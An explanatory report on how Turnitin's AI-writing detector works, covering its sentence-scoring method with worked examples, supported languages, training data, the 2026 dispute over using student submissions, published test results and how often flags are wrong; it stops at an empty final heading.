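# How Turnitin's AI-Writing Detector Works

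## What does Turnitin's AI percentage measure, and which papers get one?

Turnitin is a company in Oakland, California, that sells plagiarism-checking software to schools, universities and publishers. Its main product compares each student paper with a large archive of earlier student papers, web pages and published work. Turnitin (2026) reports having over 17,000 customers in 185 countries. On 4 April 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company updated the software to include a detector that estimates how much of a paper a language model wrote. According to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), the detector processed 38.5 million papers in its first six weeks and estimated that just under a tenth of them contained at least 20% AI writing.

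Turnitin's report on a paper gives two percentages that measure unrelated things. The similarity score is the share of the paper that matches text in the archive, and an instructor can check it by comparing the paper with the matching source. The AI percentage comes from a model's prediction about whether a person or a program wrote the prose, so there is no matching source to check. Turnitin states in its FAQ that neither number influences the other. An old essay copied word for word could get 100% similarity and 0% AI, while a fresh ChatGPT essay could get close to the reverse.

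### Some terms

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes by picking a likely next token, which is a word or part of one. After "The committee approved the", an LLM might give "budget" a probability of 30%, "proposal" 20% and "banana" almost zero. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Turnitin's detector is a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, in this case human-written and AI-generated. Spam filters work the same way. They learn patterns from thousands of emails that people have marked "spam" or "not spam", then use those patterns to sort new emails. Like the LLMs whose text it is meant to detect, Turnitin's detector is a transformer, a neural-network design that relates every word in a passage to the others. In "The student lost the essay because it was on an old laptop", a transformer can link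 "it" to "essay" and not to "student".

Recall and false positive rate measure how well such a classifier works. In a white paper on the detector's design and testing, Turnitin (2024) illustrates both with a pile of 100 documents, 40 by an LLM and 60 by people. If the detector labels 30 of the 40 AI documents as AI, its recall is 30/40, or 75%. If it also labels 3 of the 60 human documents as AI, its false positive rate is 3/60, or 5%. Improving one measure can worsen the other, since a detector that labels everything AI has 100% recall but also a 100% false positive rate. Turnitin declines to report plain accuracy, with good reason. In a pile of 99 human documents and one AI document, a program that labels every document human is 99% accurate but detects no AI writing.

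The false positive rate is the share of human-written documents that the detector flags, but it is easy to mistake for the chance that a flagged document is human-written. In Turnitin's example, the detector flags 33 documents, 3 of them human-written, so 9% of its flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is 5%. If the example had fewer AI-written documents, a larger share of the flags would be wrong, but the false positive rate would still be 5%.

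Early public discussion of AI detectors leaned on two simpler measures, perplexity and burstiness. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, by a language model's reckoning. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give a perplexity of 2. Replacing the middle one with an odd word that has a probability of 0.01 raises the perplexity to about 7.4. LLMs favour probable words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Burstiness measures variation, for instance in sentence length. Four sentences of 19, 20, 21 and 20 words have the same average length as four of 6, 38, 11 and 25, but the second set is far burstier, and human writing tends to be more like the second set.

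Turnitin acknowledges that both measures detect something real. But according to its FAQ, nobody programmed the detector to compute either one; the model learned its own statistical patterns from examples, including differences in word probability. So a student who argues that Turnitin flagged their prose because it has low perplexity is guessing about the model, though the guess is plausible.

### What the percentage counts

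The detector gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, labels every sentence above a set threshold as AI, and reports the percentage of sentences with that label. It counts only what Turnitin calls "qualifying text", which means full sentences in paragraphs, as in an essay, article or dissertation. It excludes lists, headings, references, data tables, formulas and code. In *Using the AI Writing Report*, Turnitin also tells instructors that the model does not reliably detect AI in poetry, scripts or annotated bibliographies.

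The detector also predicts what counts as a sentence, and it can be wrong. In August 2023, Turnitin fixed a bug that had occasionally highlighted bibliography entries as AI writing, according to its release notes, *AI writing detection model*. The same update let the detector process long-form prose inside tables.

The percentage covers only the prose in a paper, so it can differ from the share of the whole file that AI wrote. For example, a 2,000-word lab report might be half prose and half bullet lists and tables of readings. If the detector labels 25 of its 50 prose sentences as AI, the instructor sees 50%, though those sentences make up only about a quarter of the file. If the student wrote all 50 sentences but had ChatGPT produce every list and table, half the file is AI-generated, but the instructor sees 0% as long as the detector labels each sentence correctly.

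The percentage is based on how many sentences the model labeled as AI-written, regardless of how sure it was about each one, so 50% doesn't mean even odds that the student used AI. An instructor sees 100% whether every sentence scored near 1 or just above the threshold.

The percentage is only a rough estimate of how much of the prose is AI-written. To limit false accusations against human writers, Turnitin accepts that the detector will miss some AI text. It gives the example of a paper marked 50% that could contain as much as 65% AI writing. The company also tells instructors not to use the percentage as the sole basis for action against a student. THE Journal reported that some instructors were confused about how to interpret the scores during the detector's first six weeks.

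In English papers, the percentage includes LLM text that someone has since run through a paraphrasing tool, such as QuillBot, or through a "bypasser" or "humanizer", which alters AI text so that it reads as human. It is not supposed to include ordinary spelling and grammar corrections. Turnitin tested human-written documents with corrections from Grammarly, a writing assistant, and found that in most cases the detector did not flag the changes. But Grammarly can now also draft and rewrite whole passages, and Turnitin expects its detector to flag those.

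### Which papers get a score

At launch, the detector accepted English papers of 150 words or more. Turnitin raised the minimum to 300 in May 2023. Annie Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, said that accuracy improves with a little more text and that Turnitin wanted to focus on long-form writing. Turnitin had another reason to avoid short papers. When it compared native English speakers with second-language writers, it found that papers below the minimum length had a false positive rate significantly above its 1% target and a wider gap between the two groups.

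The 300 words must be prose. The lab report above qualifies with 1,000, but a 900-word worksheet with only 250 words in paragraphs does not. On December 6, 2023, an update introduced a bug that let shorter papers receive scores. Turnitin fixed it on December 15 and warned that those scores were likely less accurate.

Turnitin also sets a maximum length. An older help page, *AI Writing Detection*, lists it as 15,000 words, and the company doubled it to 30,000 in July 2024. That is enough for most coursework but well short of many doctoral dissertations. Turnitin is inconsistent about what counts toward the limit, which applies to qualifying text in the release notes but to the file in the FAQ. The file has to be a .docx, .pdf, .txt or .rtf under 100 MB.

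Many papers get no score for reasons unrelated to their text. According to Turnitin's *Why can't I see the AI writing detection report?*, the institution needs a licence for Turnitin Originality, one of the company's paid products. (Customers of iThenticate 2.0, another Turnitin product, can buy detection as an add-on.) Administrators can also switch detection off, and Turnitin then does not run it on that institution's papers. A paper submitted before the launch, or while detection was off, gets a percentage only if someone submits it again. When Turnitin updates its model, existing reports keep their old percentages unless someone resubmits the papers, and the new percentages may differ.

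### The asterisk

A paper that meets every condition can still come back without a number. In May 2023 Turnitin began putting an asterisk beside scores under 20%, because false positives had proved more common in that range. In July 2024 it stopped showing those numbers. A result from 1% to 19% now appears as "*%", with no highlighted sentences, and 0% means the detector found no AI text in the qualifying sentences. Older reports still show the low scores.

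If a paper has 100 qualifying sentences and the detector labels 20 of them AI, the instructor sees 20% and those 20 sentences highlighted. If it labels 19, the instructor sees only an asterisk, which looks the same for 2% as for 19%. Turnitin withholds the figure in this range because the detector is more likely to have mislabeled human writing, so an asterisk doesn't necessarily mean that the paper contains a little AI writing.

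### Who sees the report

In its launch announcement, Turnitin (2023) offered the detector to "all non-student users" with access to Similarity Reports, which in practice means instructors and administrators. Students see the results only if an instructor shares them, but Turnitin's current help pages are inconsistent about whether students can open the report themselves. In the FAQ, Turnitin states that students cannot see the AI percentage or the report, though an instructor can download the report as a PDF and pass it on. In the guide for instructors, Turnitin says that once an instructor makes the report available, students can open it from their own Similarity Report and see the percentage and the highlights.

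### Languages

The detector handled only English for its first seventeen months. Turnitin has since added six languages, most of them in the second half of 2026.

| Language | Released | LLMs Turnitin named as targets at release |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4 April 2023 | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 |
| Spanish | 12 September 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Japanese | 2 April 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 18 August 2026 | 18 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
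| Turkish, German, Dutch | 6 October 2026 | No list in the release notes |

In November 2026 Turnitin announced French and Greek detectors for 2 December.

These are separate models, as Turnitin says in its release notes for Arabic and the October languages, and they go out of date at different times. Turnitin improved the Spanish model's detection of GPT-5 in May 2026, nine months after GPT-5's release. If a Spanish essay and an English essay get the same percentage, the scores come from different detectors with different training.

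In an addendum to its white paper, Turnitin outlines how it builds a detector for a new language. It keeps the general transformer design of the English model, but most of the rest is new. The engineers typically start from a different base model, a transformer that has already learned the language's patterns from a large body of text, and train it further as a classifier. They also need a new tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the network processes it. An English tokenizer might cut "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful", but it would cut Japanese, which puts no spaces between words, into much less useful pieces. A new sentence splitter finds where sentences begin and end, which matters because the final score is a count of sentences. Speakers of the language, inside and outside the company, help create and vet the training and test documents. Turnitin plans to release a model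 only if it wrongly flags under 1% of human-written documents from before 2019 in that language.

Another classifier identifies each paper's language so that Turnitin can run the right detector. If a paper mixes languages, Turnitin uses the detector for the language with the most text, so a mostly Spanish essay with long English quotations goes to the Spanish detector. A paper in an unsupported language gets no report. Turnitin's white paper allows the minimum length to vary by language, but its guide for instructors gives 300 words for all seven languages.

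The biggest functional difference between the languages is that only the English detector includes detection of AI text disguised with paraphrasing or bypasser tools. Turnitin doesn't offer this for an essay that a student generates in German and runs through a rewording tool. A low percentage on a German paper is therefore weaker evidence that the student wrote it than a low percentage on an English one.

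## How does the detector turn a paper into a score?

Turnitin's fullest account of its scoring method is in the August 2024 version of its white paper. That version describes AIW-2, the English model that replaced the launch model, AIW-1, in December 2023. Turnitin changed the English design again in October 2026 but has explained the newer version in far less detail, so this section starts with AIW-2.

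### The 2024 method

As Turnitin describes it, the calculation goes like this:

1. The software splits the paper into sentences and drops whatever isn't prose.
2. It takes a segment of about five to ten sentences from the start of the paper, moves forward one sentence, takes another segment, and continues to the end. Each segment therefore shares all but one of its sentences with the next.
3. The transformer gives each segment a single score from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means an AI is highly unlikely to have written the segment, and 1 means AI authorship is strongly plausible.
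4. Each sentence gets a weighted average of the scores of all the segments that contain it.
5. If that average is above a set threshold, the software labels the sentence AI.
6. The share of qualifying sentences labelled AI becomes the percentage, or an asterisk if it is below 20%.

The transformer scores segments of a few hundred words because a single sentence contains too few words for a reliable prediction. For example, either a person or a program could have written "The results were significant."

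The first step can drop sentences longer than the software's limit, as well as lists and headings. Turnitin raised that limit in August 2023 so that the software could process very long sentences.

Turnitin hasn't published the weights in step 4 or the threshold in step 5. It sets the threshold, which differs between models, to catch as many AI sentences and flag as few human ones as possible. It chose the threshold and the 20% cutoff together, aiming for fewer than 1% of human-written papers to get a number.

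Turnitin (2023) described the last steps differently in its launch FAQ. It said the overall percentage came from "the average scores of all the segments" and did not mention counting sentences above a threshold. The white paper and the current FAQ both describe counting. Either Turnitin changed the method after launch or the first FAQ simplified it. The two methods can give very different results. If every segment in a paper scored 0.6, averaging would give 60%, but counting sentences with a threshold of 0.5 would give 100%.

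### A worked example

The following example is invented. A student wrote sentences 1 to 6 of a 12-sentence paper, and ChatGPT wrote sentences 7 to 12. Each segment is five sentences long, so the paper has eight segments, which cover sentences 1–5, 2–6, 3–7 and so on up to 8–12. Suppose the transformer gives each segment a score equal to its share of AI sentences, and that all segments count equally in the averages. The eight segments then score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1.

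Sentence 6 is in five segments, which score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so its average is 0.4. Sentence 7 is in the segments that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so its average is 0.6.

| Sentence | Writer | Segments containing it | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Student | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Student | 3 | 0.07 |
| 4 | Student | 4 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Student | 5 | 0.24 |
| 6 | Student | 5 | 0.40 |
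| 7 | ChatGPT | 5 | 0.60 |
| 8 | ChatGPT | 5 | 0.76 |
| 9 | ChatGPT | 4 | 0.85 |
| 10 | ChatGPT | 3 | 0.93 |
| 11 | ChatGPT | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | ChatGPT | 1 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the software labels sentences 7 to 12 as AI and reports 50%, which is correct. At 0.65, it misses sentence 7 and reports 42%. At 0.35, it wrongly flags sentence 6, which the student wrote, and reports 58%.

The real transformer's score reflects how plausible AI authorship is, so a segment with two AI sentences out of five won't necessarily score 0.4. But the averaging works the same way whatever the segment scores are.

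### Where human and AI text meet

The writer changes abruptly in the example, but the sentence scores climb gradually from 0.07 to 0.93 over eight sentences. Four of the five segments containing sentence 6, the last human sentence, also contain at least one AI sentence, which raises its score. Four of the five segments containing sentence 7, the first AI sentence, also contain at least one human sentence, which lowers its score. The sentences next to the switch are therefore the most likely to be mislabeled.

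Turnitin found this pattern in its own data. In an update from Annie Chechitelli seven weeks after launch, Turnitin (2023) reported that 54% of wrongly highlighted human sentences were right next to actual AI writing, 26% were two sentences away and 10% were three away. The remaining 10% were not near any AI writing. Chechitelli's follow-up post, *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, advised instructors to treat highlighted sentences as "areas of interest". That advice is sensible for this design, since the highlights show roughly where AI text is more reliably than they show who wrote a particular sentence.

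A single switch between human and AI writing matters little in a long paper, where one mislabelled sentence in 100 changes the result by one percentage point. Frequent switches can cause larger errors. If the student and ChatGPT had written alternate sentences of the 12-sentence paper, every segment would contain two or three AI sentences, and every sentence would score between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector would report 100% AI writing with a threshold of 0.35 and 0% with a threshold of 0.65, although the true figure is 50%.

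### Short papers

Short papers can produce the same lopsided results. If a paper is only one segment long, all its sentences share one score and get the same label. In the example, a five-sentence paper with two AI sentences would have a segment score of 0.4, so the detector would report 100% with a threshold of 0.35 and 0% with a threshold of 0.5. At launch, when the minimum length was 150 words, Turnitin warned instructors that results on papers of a few hundred words would be mostly "all or nothing", and that the detector could flag a mixed paper as entirely AI-generated.

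Raising the minimum to 300 words made single-segment papers less common, but papers with only a few segments have nearly the same problem. Twelve sentences of 25 words each would just meet that minimum. If the segments in the example were ten sentences long, which is within Turnitin's stated range, the paper would have only three, scoring 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. All 12 sentences would score between 0.4 and 0.6, so the result would again be 100% with a threshold of 0.35 and 0% with a threshold of 0.65.

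The 20% cutoff also protects short papers less than long ones. Suppose the student wrote all 12 sentences, but the transformer wrongly gives a score of 1 to three five-sentence segments (4–8, 5–9 and 6–10) and 0 to the rest. Sentences 6, 7 and 8 would each average 0.6, and no other sentence would average above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, those three sentences would be flagged and the instructor would see 25%. The same mistake in the middle of a 60-sentence paper would also flag three sentences, but they would be only 5% of the paper, so the instructor would see just an asterisk. Consecutive mistakes like these are quite plausible because neighbouring segments share most of their text.

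### Opening and closing sentences

Sentences 1 and 12 in the example are in only one segment each, and sentences 2 and 11 are in two. Those in the middle are in five. Averaging over several segments reduces the effect of a mistake in any one of them, but this helps sentences near either end less because they are in fewer segments. If the transformer wrongly gave the first segment a score of 0.6, sentence 1 would also score 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. Sentence 2 would score only 0.3, because its other segment scored 0.

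Soon after launch, Turnitin noticed more false positives in the first few and last few sentences of papers. On 24 May 2023 it changed how it combines the scores of those sentences, but it has not published the new rule. Turnitin attributed the errors to these sentences often being introductions or conclusions "written in a generic way". That makes sense, since an LLM would also write predictable sentences like "This essay will discuss the causes of the First World War". The small number of segments at each end probably added to the errors, though Turnitin didn't mention it. Changing how scores are combined could reduce errors from either cause.

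The same update made the detector find segment boundaries more precisely, which Turnitin said could occasionally move a boundary. An unchanged paper resubmitted after the update could therefore get a different result.

### Why a transformer?

Turnitin's detector uses a transformer instead of a simpler method that computes perplexity and burstiness and compares them with fixed limits. In the white paper, Turnitin says it chose a transformer because it is more flexible and performs better, and because hand-picked measures miss many of the subtler differences between human and AI writing.

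Perplexity reduces a whole passage to one number. A passage in which every token has a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, but so does a four-token passage in which the first three tokens have a probability of 0.9 and the fourth has a probability of about 0.086. The first passage is equally predictable throughout, while the second has three highly predictable tokens followed by a surprising one. Turnitin says that LLM text tends to have more consistent probabilities, so their order and spread provide useful information that perplexity doesn't capture. An engineer could add a measure of consistency, and then more measures for whatever that one missed. A transformer can learn which patterns are useful from labelled examples, including patterns that nobody has named.

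In the 2024 design, the transformer processes only one segment at a time, which limits what it can learn. It could pick up a link between two sentences in the same paragraph, but it could not detect that all eight paragraphs of an essay end with the same sort of summary, because no segment is long enough to contain them.

Turnitin says in its FAQ that nobody programmed the detector to compute perplexity or burstiness, and also that its classifiers "are trained to detect these differences in word probability". Both statements can be true because a network can learn to respond to predictable wording without calculating perplexity and comparing it with a limit. If AI text tends to use more predictable words, training will strengthen anything in the network that responds to them, because that response helps it get the training labels right.

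The older passage, on word probability, appeared almost word for word in the launch FAQ and still uses GPT-3 and ChatGPT as its examples. In the newer passage, Turnitin also acknowledges that it may not be able to explain an individual prediction feature by feature.

### The paraphrase label, 2024 to 2026

AIW-2 was meant to recognise AI text even after a paraphrasing tool had reworded it, but it labelled that text the same as other AI text. In July 2024 Turnitin added a second model, AIR-1, to tell the two apart. Turnitin reasoned that paraphrasing tools used a different architecture from standard LLMs and so left a distinct statistical signature.

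AIR-1 ran after AIW-2, and only if AIW-2 had labelled at least 20% of a paper as AI. It checked only the sentences labelled AI, using the same sliding segments and averages as AIW-2, and tagged those that also seemed to be paraphrased. The report highlighted tagged sentences in purple and the other sentences labelled AI in blue.

Suppose a paper had 40 sentences and AIW-2 labelled 10 of them AI. The overall score would be 25%. If AIR-1 then tagged 6 of those 10 as AI-paraphrased, the report would divide the 25% into 10% "AI-generated only" and 15% "AI-generated text that was AI-paraphrased". AIR-1 could change the split but not the total. It examined only the sentences AIW-2 had labelled AI, so it couldn't catch a paraphrased sentence that AIW-2 had labelled human.

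Turnitin tuned AIR-1 to avoid highlighting text in purple when it hadn't been paraphrased, even if that meant missing some paraphrasing, because an instructor might take a purple highlight as a sign of misconduct.

In August 2025 Turnitin extended detection to text altered by bypassers, which are tools designed to evade detection. It kept the same two colours and, according to its release notes, put bypassed text in the "AI-generated only" category, which made that name misleading. An instructor looking at a blue sentence couldn't tell whether it came straight from ChatGPT or had been through a bypasser. But in November 2025 Turnitin announced a separate percentage for each of the three kinds of text in Clarity, its online writing workspace, for blocks of more than 300 words that students paste in.

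On 4 August 2026 Turnitin dropped the purple highlights, and English reports now use blue for all likely AI text. Turnitin said that changes in LLMs and writing tools had made the signals separating plain AI text from modified AI text harder to interpret. It also wanted to avoid unwarranted misconduct reviews, since the two colours could make readers more certain about which tools a student had used than the evidence supported. In the iThenticate release notes, Turnitin added that only the presentation was changing and that the detector would still check for paraphrased and bypassed text.

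This weakens the original case for AIR-1, which depended on paraphrasing tools leaving their own recognizable patterns in the text. Turnitin hasn't fully explained why the signals became harder to interpret, but one plausible reason is that more paraphrasing tools now run on LLMs, so their output looks more like ordinary LLM text. Instructors have reason to be wary of using purple highlights in older reports to argue that a student used QuillBot.

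### The October 2026 design

In October 2026 Turnitin changed the architecture of the English model to improve accuracy where a paper switches between human and AI text. Turnitin now says the model scores each sentence in the context of the text around it. The remaining steps, from the threshold to the 20% cutoff, are unchanged.

In the 2024 design, the transformer scored segments, and the software averaged those scores to get sentence scores. This blurred the sentence scores near a switch between human and AI writing. A model that scores sentences directly can use the surrounding text as evidence without giving neighbouring sentences nearly the same score. If it worked perfectly on the 12-sentence example, it would give sentences 1 to 6 a score of 0 and sentences 7 to 12 a score of 1. Thresholds of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 would all produce the correct 50%. Real papers will still have unclear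 cases, such as a ChatGPT sentence that the student half rewrote.

Turnitin has disclosed little else about the new design. It hasn't said how much surrounding text the model uses, which could be anything from a few sentences to the whole paper. It also hasn't published the threshold, the size of the network or the base model. It's unclear whether opening and closing sentences still get special treatment, and whether one model handles ordinary, paraphrased and bypassed AI text together. The white paper doesn't answer these questions because it predates the design by two years.

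Turnitin announced the change for English only. It still describes its Arabic detector as cutting papers into overlapping segments, giving each sentence the scores of the segments it appears in, and pooling those scores. The problems with boundaries and short papers in the worked example are therefore still relevant to Arabic papers.

Parts of the English FAQ are also out of date. The page describes the October design, but further down Turnitin still warns that results on short papers will be mostly "all or nothing", because the model predicts "on a single segment without the opportunity to overlap". That sentence dates from the launch FAQ and describes the old method. The new model might handle short mixed papers better, or it might still do poorly on them because they provide too little context. An instructor whose student gets 100% on a 350-word paper can't tell from the FAQ whether the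 warning still applies.

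## What was the detector trained on, and what do Turnitin's own tests show?

Turnitin describes the training data for AIW-2 in a few paragraphs of its 2024 white paper. The human-written examples are academic papers from roughly two decades, covering many countries and subjects. Turnitin generated the AI examples itself to mirror papers it knew people had written.

The mirroring matters because it makes the classifier rely on wording rather than topic. If most of the human examples were history essays and most of the AI examples were biology reports, the classifier could get nearly every training label right just by recognising biology. It would then flag reports that biology students had written themselves.

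Students use LLMs in different ways, so Turnitin varied its prompts, from ones that asked for a whole essay to ones that produced complicated mixtures of human and AI writing. For AIW-2, it added AI text that a paraphrasing tool had reworded, which AIW-1's training data lacked. For AIR-1, it also used AI to reword human-written text.

Turnitin made sure the training data included writing by second-language learners, English users from non-English-speaking countries, and students at colleges with diverse enrolments, as well as writing in less common subjects such as anthropology and geology. A classifier trained on few essays by second-language writers might learn to treat simple, repetitive phrasing as a sign of AI. Adding more of those essays, labelled human, should reduce that error. How much it helps depends partly on how many are added, and Turnitin doesn't say how many it used.

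Turnitin also hasn't disclosed the size of the training set, the ratio of human to AI text, or the share from each LLM, country or subject. It deliberately withholds the names of the paraphrasing and bypasser tools because students could use the list to find a tool that isn't on it. In its current FAQ, Turnitin says it trains its models on a "vast inhouse corpus of academic data", but not how much of that corpus came from papers students submitted.

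### The 2026 dispute over student work

Turnitin planned to introduce new user terms on 14 July 2026 that would have let it use submitted work for "improving or developing AI tools and other products, features, or services" (Osborne Sandford, 2026, *Turnitin considers using students’ submitted work to train AI tools*). That wording covers the detector and any other AI product Turnitin might build. *A supplier shouldn’t be able to rewrite who owns students’ essays* (Dickinson, 2026) recounts that the day before the terms were due to take effect, Turnitin paused them for 60 days after UK university bodies intervened. It then promised no changes in the 2026–27 academic year, and now plans to redraft the terms with UCISA, a UK professional body. Turnitin told critics that it has not used student data to develop generative AI and has no plans to use student essays that way. Dickinson, a students'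 union officer at York, noted that this denial is narrower than the proposed terms, which covered AI tools in general. It doesn't cover the detector, which doesn't generate text. A Turnitin spokesperson told Times Higher Education that the company may use anonymised submissions to improve its detection and assessment tools (*Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI*, 2026).

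At least one existing contract already allowed for this. The University of Ottawa's *Data Usage Rights* lets Turnitin train the detector on a customer's submissions only if the customer has switched the detector on and doesn't keep its papers in a private repository. Arcadia University (2026) dropped AI detection in June, before the July dispute, because its new contract would have given Turnitin a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use student papers to develop products, including AI ones. It kept the similarity checker. Southampton decided not to renew its Turnitin contract after 2026–27 and began phasing the software out immediately. UCL is phasing out Feedback Studio, Turnitin's submission and marking product, during this academic year, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). Gargan's *University of Glasgow Assures Students No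 Submitted Work Will Be Used* (2026) reports that Glasgow told students Turnitin had confirmed in writing that no submitted work would train AI models. That promise is broader than Turnitin's public one, and Glasgow also pointed to its own data protection agreement. Whether a student's essay can end up in the detector's training data therefore seems to depend on the contract their university signed.

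### Which LLMs does it cover?

Turnitin designed the launch model to detect text from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. On an old product page, *AI Writing Detection Capabilities*, the company reasoned that GPT-4's writing was much like its predecessors', so the detector could handle it too. In its own later tests, AIW-1 caught only 39.7% of GPT-4 documents, while AIW-2 caught 76.8%, although Turnitin still trained AIW-2 mainly to detect GPT-3.5. The company credits the improvement to the paraphrased text, which made the training data more varied.

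By November 2026, Turnitin listed 33 LLMs from eight developers that its English detector can detect. The newest are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro, which Turnitin dates to March 2026. The list lacks the strongest public models of late 2026, which are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. It includes one Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2, but none from Moonshot or Alibaba. It also leaves out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, presumably because few students still use them.

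The detector may be able to identify text from models it wasn't trained on. In August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, Turnitin announced that its detector could identify GPT-5 text even though it hadn't been trained on any. The company cited early internal tests on documents that were entirely AI-generated, but didn't give a recall figure.

The claim is plausible because LLMs write in similar ways, but the older results show that detection rates are hard to predict from one model to another. AIW-1 caught 99.4% of documents by Llama-2, a Meta model released after AIW-1's launch, but under 40% of those by GPT-4, which came from the same developer as the models AIW-1 was built to detect. So readers can learn little from a model's place on the list without a recall figure, and Turnitin doesn't give one for any of the 33 models.

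### The white paper's results

The fullest set of results is in the white paper. All of them are for models that Turnitin has since replaced.

| Test | Documents | AIW-1 | AIW-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human writing wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Pre-2019 papers, by document | 719,877 | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| Pre-2019 papers, by sentence | 719,877 | 0.42% | 0.33% |
| Native English writers | about 9,000 in both groups | 1.30% | 0.87% |
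| Second-language writers | (same set) | 1.35% | 0.86% |
| **AI writing caught** | | | |
| Standard set, by document | 2,970 | 89.83% | 91.18% |
| Standard set, by sentence | 2,970 | 91.22% | 95.06% |
| Paraphrased AI text, by document | 1,768 | 51.7% | 78.34% |
| Paraphrased AI text, by sentence | 1,768 | 45.56% | 85.22% |
| Text by Gemini Pro 1.0 | 3,550 | Not tested | 87.25% |
| Text by Llama-2 | 6,649 | 99.4% | 99.2% |
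| Text by GPT-4 | 7,610 | 39.7% | 76.8% |

The pre-2019 papers predate GPT-3, so any flag on them is a false positive. AIW-2 wrongly flagged about 3,700 of them. Turnitin had run a similar test on 800,000 pre-GPT papers by May 2023, when THE Journal reported a false positive rate of under 1%.

This very large test is good evidence that the detector rarely flagged that kind of writing. It's weaker evidence about students in 2026, who may use software that smooths their sentences and may pick up phrases from chatbots. Turnitin can't easily test on recent papers because it can't be sure who wrote them.

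Turnitin also says that it runs a test like this before every release and adjusts the model if necessary to keep false positives under 1%. This makes the test less independent, because a model adjusted to do well on a set of papers tends to do slightly better on them than on new ones. With 700,000 papers the effect is probably small, at least if Turnitin only adjusts a few settings such as the threshold.

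In papers that mix human and AI writing, the share of human sentences wrongly flagged is likely to be well above 0.33%. That figure comes from papers with no AI text, so it excludes errors near AI writing. In Turnitin's 2023 data, 90% of wrongly highlighted sentences were within three sentences of AI writing.

The standard set used to measure recall includes fully AI-generated papers and mixed ones, but Turnitin doesn't say how many of each. Mixed papers are presumably harder to detect, so a different proportion of them would give a different recall. Turnitin also generated the GPT-4, Llama-2 and Gemini documents with its own automated prompting system. A student who spends an hour rewriting ChatGPT's draft may produce something quite unlike them.

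The second-language test combined three collections of human-written English, two of them written by learners. To check whether the small gap between the groups could be due to chance, Turnitin drew many random samples from the same documents and recalculated the rates each time, a method called bootstrap resampling. The results for the two groups overlapped heavily, so Turnitin found no statistically significant difference.

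The test would easily have exposed a large bias, such as a detector that flagged 5% of second-language papers and 1% of the others, but it couldn't rule out a small one. Going by its rates, AIW-2 flagged only about 78 of the 9,000 documents. If the groups were the same size, that's about 39 in each, and a gap of nearly 0.4 percentage points could arise by chance. AIW-1 missed the company's 1% target for both groups but met it on the pre-2019 papers, so the false positive rate depends on whose writing is in the test.

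AIR-1, the paraphrase model, wrongly labelled 2.91% of plain AI sentences as paraphrased and 9.01% of paraphrased AI sentences as plain AI. Its test set also contained 748 human-written documents that AI had fully paraphrased and 975 that it had partly paraphrased. Turnitin gives no results for these documents in the white paper, so it doesn't show how often the detector labels an essay as AI-generated when a student wrote it and then ran it through QuillBot.

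Turnitin doesn't appear to have published a comparable table for any of its 2025 or 2026 models. The FAQ gives the English model's target of under 1% and the size of its pre-release test, but no measured rates. The October 2026 design was supposed to improve accuracy where human and AI text meet, but Turnitin hasn't said by how much.

### The cost of avoiding false positives

Raising a model's threshold reduces false positives but also causes it to miss more AI-written sentences. A better model can reduce both kinds of error, as AIW-2 mostly did compared with AIW-1, but Turnitin still has to choose a threshold.

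In Turnitin's example, a paper scored 50% could be as much as 65% AI. If that paper had 100 qualifying sentences, 65 of them AI-written, and the detector flagged no human sentences, it would have caught 50 AI sentences and missed 15. Its sentence recall would be 50/65, or 77%.

That is worse than AIW-2's average in either of the white paper's sentence tests. A score of 50% would imply about 53 AI sentences at the standard set's 95% recall, and about 59 at the paraphrased set's 85%. So 65% looks like a cautious figure for a difficult paper, not a typical one. The score can also be too high, because some of the 50 labelled sentences could be the student's own, but Turnitin doesn't give a matching lower figure.

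### How many flags are wrong?

The chance that a flagged paper is human-written depends partly on how common AI-written papers are. If p is the share of papers that are AI-written, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

(1 − p) × f / [(1 − p) × f + p × r].

Here is the result for 1,000 papers with AIW-2's figures, a recall of 91.18% and a false positive rate of 0.51%:

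| AI-written papers | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 273.5 | 3.6 | 1% |
| 100 | 91.2 | 4.6 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 36% |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row, because most of the papers in every row are human-written, but the number of correct flags changes much more. In a course where almost nobody uses AI, more than a third of the flagged students would be innocent, even though the detector wrongly flags only about one human-written paper in 200.

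Lower recall makes this worse. If GPT-4 had written 10 of the 1,000 papers, AIW-1 would catch about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 7 human-written papers, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

These calculations treat all flags alike. A score of 100% is probably stronger evidence than a score of 22%, since Turnitin found more false positives among low scores, but the company hasn't published false positive rates for different scores.

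AIW-2's small false positive rate would still produce about 510 false flags a year at a university that checks 100,000 human-written papers annually. A student who submits 40 papers during a degree would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag if each paper carried the same independent risk. The risk surely varies between students, though. Most would never get a false flag, and a few whose style resembles an LLM's might get several.

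### How common are AI-written papers?

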